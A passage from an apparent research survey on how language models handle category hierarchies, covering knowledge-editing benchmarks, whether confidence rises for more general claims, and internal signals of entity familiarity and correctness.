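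The rise could come from co-occurrence rather than inheritance, as could the right angles in word vectors. A change that makes "pitbull" lead to "cat" may also make it lead to "meow" because "cat" and "meow" often appear together in text, even if the model infers nothing about pitbulls from their category.

The weight edits rarely carry over to questions in the reverse direction. Asked to complete a phrase like "One type of cat is a", the model chose the edited subject after only 10% of ROME edits and 5% of fine-tuning edits. A ROME edit takes effect when the model reads the subject's name, which is missing from these prompts because it is the answer. Stating the edit in the prompt scored 100%, but Powell and colleagues suspect that this is trivial, since the prompt has just mentioned the subject.

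Some of the gap between the model and people probably reflects a difference in instructions. The instructions for people explained that a subject inherits the properties of its new category, and gave the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. The model got a single sentence. Still, the human score shows that the questions have clear answers.

The team also compared common subjects such as Labradors with rare ones such as Pekingese, which occurred about a tenth as often in a large collection of text. If the model had learned many properties directly from texts about each breed, the properties of rare breeds should be easier to change. ROME's consistency was 45% for rare subjects and 40% for common ones, compared with 48% and 47% for edits in the prompt. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to show much.

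### Redefining a category

Researchers can also edit the category itself and leave its members alone. Wang, Mao and colleagues did this in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) with ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from the DBpedia database. An edit might give *publisher* the definition of *skyscraper*. If the model applies the new definition, it should no longer count Victoria University Press as a publisher. The benchmark's "instance change" score is the drop in the share of instances that the model places in the category.

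These results are for new definitions taken from a related concept. Definitions from unrelated concepts gave similar figures. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat: accuracy on new definition | Llama 2 7B Chat: instance change | Mistral 7B: accuracy on new definition | Mistral 7B: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0 |
| ROME | 92% | 33 | 96% | 11 |
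| MEMIT | 91% | 31 | 95% | 17 |
| Edit in the prompt | 89% | 4 | 90% | 0.4 |

Every method taught the models most of the new wording, but most instances stayed in their original categories. Edits in the prompt, which did best on TAXI, had almost no effect here. In GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, the score was −18, meaning it accepted more instances after the edit than before.

Instance change is a doubtful measure of whether categories govern their members. Redefining a word does not change which companies people call publishers, so a model can still reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether Victoria University Press is one. The score also rises if an edit damages the model's ability to judge membership. ROME's 33 points could therefore reflect inheritance, damage or both.

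Wang and colleagues also compared concepts in the middle of the hierarchy with those at the bottom. Some methods were slightly better at changing the definitions of the bottom concepts, but the gap was too small for them to recommend treating the levels differently.

### Facts that follow from a specific edit

The birthplace example calls for a different kind of test, because the implied fact is more general than the edited one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits and questions about facts that should change or stay the same. Three of its six criteria concern facts that should change because of a logical connection:

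- Logical generalization tests facts that follow by a rule. Location is transitive, for example, so moving a landmark to a city in another country should also change its country. Other rules concern family relations.
- Compositionality I combines the edit with a fact about the new answer. After an edit to someone's birth city, a question might ask for their country of birth.
- Compositionality II approaches the edit from another subject. After an edit to the singer Prince's siblings, a question might ask about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

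Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already supply, so a model that did not know that Lyon is in France would not count as failing to connect the two facts.

In LLaMA 7B, ROME scored 54% on logical generalization for randomly chosen subjects but only 22% for popular ones. Edits in the prompt scored 71% for random subjects and 57% for popular ones. On Compositionality I, with facts recently added to Wikidata, ROME scored 48% and edits in the prompt 75%. The team suggests that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

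In a sample of 200 failures for ROME in LLaMA, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of cases it gave no real answer, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. If the model had stored the implied fact separately and the edit had not touched it, it should still have given the old answer. So the edits often disturbed related facts without correcting them.

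RippleEdits comes closest of the three benchmarks to testing order, the second of the four questions, because a rule like the one for location goes from the specific to the general but not the reverse. But the published scores average such rules with rules about siblings and parents, which have nothing to do with levels of generality, so they cannot show whether models update a country more reliably than a family relation such as an aunt.

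### What newer editors changed

Later editors do more to protect a model's other knowledge, but implied facts remain difficult. *SUIT* (2025) compared its own method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a popular method that restricts weight changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge intact. On 100 edits about popular subjects, the results were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Preservation of other correct answers |
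|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| AlphaEdit | 21% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| SUIT | 26% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Preservation improved far more than logical generalization, which *ChainEdit* (2025) describes as the most challenging category. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used RippleEdits to test models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. Logical generalization was 33% for one such model, LLaDA, and 50% for another, Dream. These figures are hard to compare with those for other models because each average covers a different set of successful edits.

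Work on ConceptEdit has moved towards long sequences of edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME mainly changed a concept's definition and not its relation to its instances, and that editing concepts damaged the model faster than editing ordinary facts. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), Xu, Ma and colleagues reduced the damage by rotating a weight matrix instead of adding to it. After 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, accuracy on new definitions was 79% with their method and 70% with AlphaEdit. For ordinary facts it was 99% and 90%. Their main results leave out instance change, so they do not show whether the new definitions affected the concepts' instances.

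In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o arrange facts in four subjects into hierarchies, then used AlphaEdit to change facts at the top, middle or bottom in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Edits at the bottom reached nearly perfect accuracy with few examples, while edits at the top levelled off at a lower accuracy. The team attributes this difference to the need to update everything below a top-level fact. Questions about broad concepts may also be harder, so the result is not clear evidence that the models represent taxonomic levels.

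Luo and colleagues also report that edits often spread too far, changing related facts that should have stayed the same. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is worse at higher or lower levels.

### Two readings of failed propagation

These failures may mean that models have only separate facts and no hierarchy they can use. Alternatively, the hierarchy may exist, but the editing methods change a single association and leave the rest unchanged.

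The way editors work supports the second reading. Xu and colleagues write the goal of methods such as MEMIT as finding new weights *W* that minimize

λ‖*WK*₀ − *W*₀*K*₀‖² + ‖*WK*₁ − *V*‖²

Here *W*₀ is the original weight matrix, *K*₁ contains the internal vectors for the edited facts, and *V* contains the outputs that would produce the new answers. *K*₀ contains vectors whose outputs should stay the same, and λ sets how heavily the formula weights keeping them the same. No term favors changing an implied fact, and if the vector for that fact is similar to those in *K*₀, the first term discourages changing it.

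Experiments with artificial knowledge show that weight edits can fail in networks that have learned connected facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) edited networks trained on a structured set of invented facts. Even edits that corrected an error lowered accuracy on related and unrelated facts, and accuracy fell further when an edit conflicted more with what the network had learned. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested whether editing one fact changed the answer to a question that combined it with a second fact. The result depended on whether the network had an addressable memory. Architecture could matter because an edit has to change every copy of a fact, and a network that looks the fact up in one place has only one copy to change.

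Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Latent Taxonomies* that ordinary training produces usable categories. They invented eight entities, arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, and gave entities on the same branch some of the same properties. They mixed sentences about these properties, but none describing the tree itself, into the training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. One further property appeared with only one entity, and they tested whether the models would extend it to that entity's closest relative.

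The models extended properties from entities in the same category more readily than from entities in other categories. When the team removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, clustering the hidden states recovered the whole tree after this training but not before. The result does not separate taxonomy from similarity, since entities with many properties in common also become similar. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only store separate facts.

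The team then trained models on a second taxonomy that regrouped the same entities. These models learned the second taxonomy less well than models that had never seen the first. But a few examples in the prompt could make a model follow a grouping that conflicted with its training. A model's category structure can therefore be slow to change through training, even when the model can follow a different structure given in its prompt.

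Edits in the prompt are a useful comparison for the benchmarks because they leave the weights intact, so a failure cannot come from damage to the weights or from a weight edit that was too narrow. If prompt edits carry over to implied facts but weight edits do not, the editing method is the likely cause of the failure. If both fail, the problem lies at least partly in the model or the test.

On RippleEdits, edits in the prompt usually do better than edits to the weights, which favours the second reading. But some of their advantage could come from copying the answer out of the prompt. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the benchmark's propagation questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit. TAXI's questions about a subject's properties avoid this problem, because "bark" does not appear in "a Siamese was a kind of dog". On those questions, edits in the prompt beat ROME by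 only four points on consistency, and the advantage disappears in the estimate that excludes ROME's failed edits. With the edit in the prompt, more than half of the properties that should have changed did not, even though the weights were intact and the model had accepted the new category.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a similar comparison with more facts. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents or put a sample of them in its prompt. The model did better with the prompt than with fine-tuning on reversed statements and on inheritance, such as inferring that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony.

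However, the prompt helped very little when the documents gave only a category's parent. This is the strictest test of inheritance, because the model has no other clues. The team put only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt, so the prompt may have lacked the one relevant fact. They also had a model write out inferences from the documents and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did better than the prompt in many cases. Weights can evidently hold the implied facts if the training data includes them directly, but that is closer to storing each fact separately than to inheriting it.

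Even when a model succeeds with the edit given in the prompt, it may not be using categories. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) found that many models relied on shallow patterns in the prompt when they had to extend properties to new concepts, though instruction-tuned models were more robust. The TAXI scores come from a single model released in 2023, so newer models might do better with the same prompt.

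The contrast between TAXI and the "daxable" questions suggests that both readings are incomplete. Models extend a new property to the right members about 80% to 90% of the time when nothing they have learned contradicts it. They do much worse when they have to give up a property they already associate with the subject. We would expect this from a model that has learned that dogs bark, that pitbulls are dogs and also, directly from texts about pitbulls, that pitbulls bark. Changing the pitbull's category would leave that last fact in place. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A combined experiment could edit a model's weights to make pitbulls cats, then test whether the model extends a new property of cats to pitbulls.

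Redundant storage would also explain why changing a town's country may not change its continent. In that case, a failed edit would show only that the model did not need to infer the continent from the country, though it might still be able to.

The benchmarks also count only the answer a model prefers. If an edit lowered the probability the model assigns to a pitbull barking from 99% to 60%, TAXI would record no change, even though the new category had affected the model. Finding such partial effects requires comparing the model's probabilities for specific and general claims.

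## Whether confidence rises as claims become more general

When asked where a little-known composer was born, a model may assign a low probability to every individual town and still have good reason to assign a high one to the country, because "Germany" is right if any German town is. The general rule, called entailment monotonicity, is that if one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable. Testing whether models follow this rule is the most direct way to study certainty, the fourth of the four questions.

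### How probability adds up along a hierarchy

Let *S* be the claim that the composer was born in Munich and *G* the claim that the composer was born in Germany. If *G* is true, the birthplace is either Munich or somewhere else in Germany, and it cannot be both. Therefore

P(*G*) = P(*S*) + P(*G* and not *S*)

The last term is the total probability of all other places in Germany. It cannot be negative, so P(*G*) is at least as large as P(*S*), and the difference between them equals this term.

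The gain therefore depends on where the other candidates lie. Here are three composers for whom Munich is the most probable town:

| Composer | Probability of each town | Germany | Most probable country | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Munich 0.30, Berlin 0.25, Hamburg 0.15, Cologne 0.10, Salzburg 0.12, Boston 0.08 | 0.80 | Germany, 0.80 | 0.92 |
| B | Munich 0.30, Lyon 0.25, Turin 0.20, Osaka 0.15, Boston 0.10 | 0.30 | Germany, 0.30 | 0.75 |
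| C | Munich 0.30, Lyon 0.25, Paris 0.20, Nice 0.15, Boston 0.10 | 0.30 | France, 0.60 | 0.90 |

For composer A, most of the doubt is about which German town is right, so naming the country instead raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80. For composer B, every candidate town is in a different country, so only the continent is a safer answer. For composer C, the most probable town, Munich, is not in the most probable country, France. The rule still holds, because France is more probable than Germany, and Germany is at least as probable as Munich.

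*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds that the implied claim is never more informative than the original. "Born on Earth," for example, has a probability of 1 but is useless as an answer.

A more general word does not always make a more general claim. "Every bird can fly" implies "every sparrow can fly", so the claim about birds is stronger and less probable. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that a baby might plausibly fit inside a shoebox but a person would not, even though every baby is a person. People read "a person" as a typical person. A test of monotonicity therefore has to check that one whole sentence implies the other, not just replace a word with its hypernym.

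### Three ways a model could respond

As with Leping's continent, a model's direct answer about the country need not match the sum over towns. For composer A, there are three broad possibilities:

- Confidence rises as it should. Asked directly, the model gives Germany a probability of about 0.80.
- Doubt about the town spills over to the country. The model gives Germany only 0.30 or 0.35, perhaps because its one internal signal is how familiar the composer's name is.
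- The two are unrelated. The model's confidence in the country is higher than its confidence in the town for some composers and lower for others, with no pattern.

A monotonicity check alone cannot distinguish the first two possibilities, because a model that gives Munich 0.30 and Germany 0.35 passes it. To detect the spillover, we have to compare the direct answer with the sum. The third possibility is easier to recognize because the general claim would get the lower number in about half of all pairs.

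If a model's doubt about a specific claim carries over fully to the more general one, it gives both claims the same confidence. This tie passes a test that only forbids confidence from falling as claims become more general, but fails a test that requires it to rise. One of the two main experiments on this question counts ties as passes and the other counts them as failures, so their failure rates are not comparable.

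### Stated probabilities for specific and general claims

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) required confidence to rise as claims became more general. They asked GPT-4o to write claims with a given probability of being true, from 10% to 90%, and removed near-duplicates and claims that nobody could reasonably assign a probability to. For each of the remaining 517 claims, GPT-4o wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version, which the team checked and corrected by hand. For example, one claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and its more general version also allows the averages to be equal.

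They set aside 117 claims for choosing a prompt and tested seven models on the other 400, or on 100 in the case of GPT-4o. They obtained probabilities in four ways:

- Direct prompting asked for a number between 0% and 100% and averaged five replies.
- Chain-of-thought prompting added "Let's think step by step".
- The argumentative method had the model write arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those, and rate the strength of each. A formula combined the ratings.
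- Token weighting took the five most probable tokens for the number and averaged them by their probabilities. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed the format reliably enough for this.

These are the shares of pairs in the right order:

| | More specific version got a lower probability | More general version got a higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, average of seven models | 58% | 72% |
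| Chain-of-thought, average | 58% | 73% |
| Argumentative method, average | 58% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B, direct prompting | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, token weighting | 76% | 83% |

Unrelated numbers would score at most 50%, and less if there were ties. Most of the models did better than that, though not by much for the more specific versions, and Gemma 7B scored close to what unrelated numbers would. The newest model in the study is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results describe models several generations old.

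The scores probably understate how well these models order claims. Freedman and Toni deliberately avoided large differences between versions, because a model could easily tell that a wildly improbable addition lowers the probability. The true gap in a pair may then be only a few points, much less than the step from 0.30 to 0.80, and the models' estimates are too imprecise to show a gap that small. With direct prompting, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to more than 15 points above or below 100% in 64% of cases. Models also tend to state round numbers, which produces ties, and the test counts every tie as a failure.

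Token weighting uses the same prompt as direct prompting but measures more finely how strongly the model favors each number. It raised GPT-4o's score on specific versions from 66% to 76%, and GPT-4o mini's from 63% to 71%. Only the method of reading the confidence had changed, so some of the apparent incoherence came from the measurement.

All methods scored worse on more specific versions than on more general ones. A possible reason is that added detail can make a claim sound more plausible. People make this mistake too. In the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983, they judge that a person is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on this problem. On the original version, Jev answered correctly all 500 times. On an edited version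 with the same logic, it chose the wrong answer all 500 times and gave the correct one an average probability under 3%. The original problem is famous, so Jev may have learned its answer without learning the rule. A high score on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence follows monotonicity in general.

However, Freedman and Toni's data do not form a taxonomy. Their more general claims are weaker statements of many kinds, and each claim has versions only one step more general or more specific. The claims are also uncertain for everyone, since Freedman and Toni wanted to know how probable a model thinks a debatable claim is, not how well it knows a settled fact. A model could order the IQ claims correctly by reasoning about their wording, but it would still need some internal sign of its own ignorance to be surer of a composer's country than of the composer's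 town.

### Confidence measured by repeated sampling

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used settled facts, taking two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. One might be "In which country was the director of *Alien* born?" The easier version supplies the result of the first step: "In which country was Ridley Scott born?" The full question requires both steps, so the team expected confidence to be at least as high for the easier version and counted a violation whenever it was lower.

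Their main measure of confidence was agreement between samples. A Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answered each question 16 times, and a language model grouped the answers by meaning. If 12 of the 16 answers were "the United Kingdom", the confidence was 0.75. By this measure, the model violated monotonicity on 31% of questions.

When the team instead asked the model to state the probability that its answer was correct, the violation rate was only 4.9%. This low rate is an artefact, because nearly all the stated scores were close to 1, and a model that gives every answer a score of 1.0 can never score the easier question lower. On a separate set of factual questions, the stated scores were also little better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A correct answer got a higher score than an incorrect one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing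 and 83% for sampled confidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the general point that coherence alone is too weak to identify anything like a belief.

Five other models had violation rates between 14% and 40% with sampled confidence. The standard errors of 7 to 9 points imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between these rates are weak evidence that the models differ.

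Matta and colleagues conclude that the 31% reflects incoherence in the model itself, but they also explain why this is hard to establish. Sampling measures how often a model produces an answer, which equals its degree of belief only under a further assumption. A violation could therefore mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that sampling does not reveal them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes the same ambiguity for probes. If the probabilities read off by the probes fit no consistent distribution, the model may have no beliefs about the claims, or the probes may have missed them.

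To separate the two explanations, Matta and colleagues propose checking whether a measure gives the same confidence to different wordings of one question. If it does and monotonicity still fails, the beliefs are at fault. Sampled confidence failed this check, differing by 0.16 on average between paraphrases. A full question and its easier version differ in wording much more than two paraphrases do, so by Matta and colleagues' criterion the violations do not show that the beliefs are incoherent.

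Chance alone would also produce violations. If the true confidence is 0.6 for both questions, two independent sets of 16 samples will give the easier question lower confidence about 43% of the time. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.8, this happens only about 7% of the time. The 31% could include many questions for which the first step made little difference. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not sampling noise, because going from 4 samples to 16 made them more visible. But the 16% increase they cite is in sensitivity to wording, not monotonicity.

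A more basic problem is that the test can count a violation on a two-step question even when the model's answers are coherent. Suppose the model wrongly identifies James Cameron as the director of *Alien* (he directed the sequel) and is 90% sure that the film's director was born in Canada. When the question names Ridley Scott instead, the model is 70% sure that he was born in the United Kingdom. This counts as a violation, but the first answer implies the second only if the model gets the first step, identifying the director, right. Some of the 31% may therefore be confident mistakes about that step.

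Places in a hierarchy would avoid this difficulty, because any town a model names, right or wrong, determines the corresponding country. MuSiQue's questions do not have this structure, and most of them have nothing to do with levels of generality, since a person's birthplace, for example, is not a more general version of a film.

### Tests that use real hierarchies

Several experiments do use taxonomies or places, but they measure something other than confidence at each level.

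The questions in *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) come closest in form to a test of whether confidence rises with generality. Models were given the name of a species and asked for its genus, family, order and so on, with four options at each level. A species counted as correct only if every level was right. For birds, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 64% of species right, and GPT-4o got 99%. GPT-4o got only 42% of artefacts from WordNet right, possibly because many objects, such as pianos, fit more than one category.

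The same team also tested models on photographs, where the specific answer is uncertain too. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, identified 54% of animals at the most specific level but got every level right for only 36%. So in about a third of the cases where it chose the right species, it chose a wrong category at a higher level. A model that knew the taxonomy and worked out the general answer from the specific one would not make these errors.

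This may not reflect a lack of confidence. The upper levels of biological taxonomies have technical names, and Tan and colleagues made the wrong options similar to the right one. A model can be certain that an image shows a fish but still be unable to pick out the fish's order from four scientific names. The more general categories here have less familiar names, and people likewise name things most readily at the basic level. A test of certainty would have to describe each category in words familiar to the model and record probabilities, whereas Tan and colleagues recorded only whether answers were right or wrong.

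Work on whether models treat "is a" as transitive has the same limitation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. It counted a model as coherent if it accepted the third claim after accepting the first two. This criterion ignores how confident the model is in each claim, so a model that was 95% sure of the first two and 60% sure of the third would pass.

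The probes of Cao and colleagues, trained only on direct parents and children, produce graded scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score relative to the control fell with each additional step up the hierarchy. It stayed above 0.10 for ancestors two to six steps away and dropped below zero at nine steps, where the probe did no better than its control. Monotonic confidence would not fall this way, because every finch is an animal, so "animal" must be at least as probable for a canary as "finch". But the score measures how easily a probe recognizes a relation between two words, not how sure the model is that the relation holds. Llama may well be certain that canaries are animals even if its vectors for the two words do not show it in a form the probe can detect.

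Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to belief by training probes on the hidden states of 12 models. One probe estimated the probability that a statement such as "Oslo is in Norway" is true, false or neither, and a second did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They then calculated how much the probabilities for each pair of statements would have to change to obey the laws of probability. Exact consistency was rare, but the changes needed were small, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

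This result is more favourable than the 31% reported by Matta and colleagues, and it suggests that probes on hidden states may give more coherent probabilities than sampled answers do. However, the two studies used different conditions, so one could find approximate coherence where the other finds violations. Dies and colleagues used statements about the locations of cities, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words. They did not include nested claims such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Europe", for which monotonicity makes a definite prediction.

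*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) starts from the nested example of Paris, France and Europe, but its experiments test whether an answer stays the same when irrelevant sentences precede the question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check that a forecast doesn't give an event a higher probability than another event it implies, but this check applies to pairs of events and doesn't test the levels of a taxonomy either.

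In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked models where well-known people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times. They recorded the most specific level (city, region, country or continent) at which at least 16 answers agreed. For LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this was the city for 60 questions and the country for 434. For Gemma 4 31B, it was the city for 1,287 and the country for 352. Cases like composer A, where the answers differ on the town but agree on the country, are therefore common, especially in small models.

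But these figures cannot show whether a model is ever less confident in a more general claim. If a model answered "Munich", Ellinger and Groh looked up the region, country and continent in Wikidata, a public database. Because the database supplies the country for each city, twenty answers can never agree less on the country than on the city. The agreement at each level is the sum from the first table, calculated outside the model. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their method assumes that a model that names a place also knows what contains it.

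None of these experiments measures a model's certainty separately at each level of a taxonomy, but a small change to Ellinger and Groh's questions would make that possible. After collecting 20 answers about a person's birthplace, a researcher could ask for the country 20 times in a new prompt and compare the share of answers naming Germany with the share of cities that are in Germany. If doubt about the city makes the model less certain of the country, the direct answers will agree on the country less than the cities do. They could also agree more, which would mean that the model has information about the country that doesn't depend on any town it can name.

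## Internal signals of knowing and not knowing

Repeated sampling measures a model's certainty from its outputs. Researchers have also looked for internal signals of whether a model knows something, and have found some that appear before the first word of the answer. Most of the signals found concern the person or thing in the question, not the level of detail the question asks for.

### How a model recalls a fact

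When a model reads the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", its early layers gather many facts about the Colosseum into the hidden state at the name's last token, before the model reads which fact is needed. Later layers then have to bring the right fact to the end of the prompt.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied this second stage in Pythia-2.8B by measuring how much each part of the model adds to the score of each possible next word. Much of the work falls to attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The team found four kinds of contribution:

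- Subject heads read the name and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises *basketball*.
- Relation heads read the question and raise many answers of the right type, such as *Italy*, *Spain* and other countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

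The contributions add up, and the correct answer scores highest because it gets both kinds of support. For example, *Italy* is linked to the Colosseum and is also a country. The team used only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten, so they did not study what happens when the model lacks the fact. They also report early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

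Still, the mechanism suggests how a model could name the right kind of thing and the wrong individual. Suppose a prompt asks for a composer's birth city, and the question alone adds 4 to the scores of *Munich*, *Berlin*, *Lyon* and *Turin*. The only other candidate is *guitar*, with a score of 0. The name then adds its own support:

| Composer | Added by the name | Munich | Munich or Berlin | Any city |
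|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 3 to *Munich* | 87% | 91% | over 99% |
| Faintly known | 1.5 each to *Munich* and *Berlin* | 41% | 82% | over 99% |
| Unknown | nothing | 25% | 50% | over 99% |

The model will almost certainly name a city in all three cases, so naming one is not evidence of what it knows about the composer. In the middle row it has good evidence for Germany, but it has to name a city, so it guesses between two. This row is an illustration, though Chughtai and colleagues did find an attention head that raises the scores of several related facts about a country together, including its currency and cities.

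The name can also support the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with *Chicago* instead of *Honolulu*. The model can be confident in this wrong answer because Chicago is a city and is strongly associated with Obama.

Models may make such errors more often on some questions than on others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that if a single linear map gives roughly the right answer for most subjects, a model can easily produce a plausible answer for a subject it has never seen, and its ignorance becomes harder to detect. Sakata and colleagues found that linear maps work fairly well for mapping a thing to its category or a town to its country, so these may be among the questions where such errors are more likely.

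### Features for known and unknown names

A model could avoid some of these errors by detecting that it does not recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for an internal signal of this recognition, mainly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they compared how often each autoencoder feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names.

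A few features were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities, and the best of them showed this pattern for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and another on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. The clearest features were in the middle layers.

To test whether the model uses these features, the team put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. These edits were about twice the length of the hidden state itself, so they show what the feature can do more than what it normally does. The team got better evidence by altering the weights so that no part of the model could write to the feature's direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The effects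 were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made later attention heads draw less information from the name, including some heads that carry the entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. An unfamiliar name may therefore hinder recall as well as trigger refusal. This could affect recall of the country as much as the town, though Ferrando and colleagues did not compare the two.

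In 2025, researchers traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model seems to refuse by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for nearly any question from a user, and features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologizes and gives no sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, so this circuit is only part of the explanation.

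The default can fail when the model knows the person but not the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because recognizing his name was enough to switch off the default. Some of the model's "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led to a refusal.

Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians with varying numbers of Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. A probe trained to tell the most viewed entities from the invented ones gave each name a familiarity score. In seven models adapted to Polish, the score rose with page views among the real entities, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In five Gemma 4 and Qwen3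 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although the probe could still tell real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation for one Llama model from 0.19 to 0.36, so the difference seems to come from how much Polish text a model has seen.

Without intervention, only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, refused questions. Moving its hidden state away from familiarity raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving it towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to 0%.

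### How far a single signal could go

A model that refuses whenever a single familiarity score falls below a threshold will make two kinds of mistake. Suppose it remembers a composer only faintly, but well enough to place the birth in Germany. If the score is below the threshold, the model will refuse to name even the country or continent, which it could get right. If the score is above the threshold, the model will name a town it does not know, much as Claude named a paper by Karpathy. Using a single score would be the case from the previous section in which doubt about the town makes the model doubt the country too.

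A graded score could do better if the model required more familiarity for a town than for a country. The model would then answer some general questions while refusing the specific ones, and judging by its answers alone, it might seem to have a separate degree of certainty at each level.

Comparing composers A and B from the previous section can distinguish the two kinds of model. Only A has mostly German candidate birthplaces. If the two names are equally familiar, a model that relies on familiarity alone would be equally sure of both composers' countries, while a model with separate certainties should give Germany a probability of about 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B.

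### Whether hidden states reveal correct answers

Familiarity is different from correctness, since a model can be wrong about a famous person. Studies that try to read correctness from hidden states usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model with an AUROC of 0.73 on the questions the model did not refuse. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. But models make fewer errors about well-known things, so part of the 0.73 could still come from familiarity.

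Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models know more than they express. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it was missing. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

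They calculated *K* with scores from outside and inside the model. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the answer. In all three models, the probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

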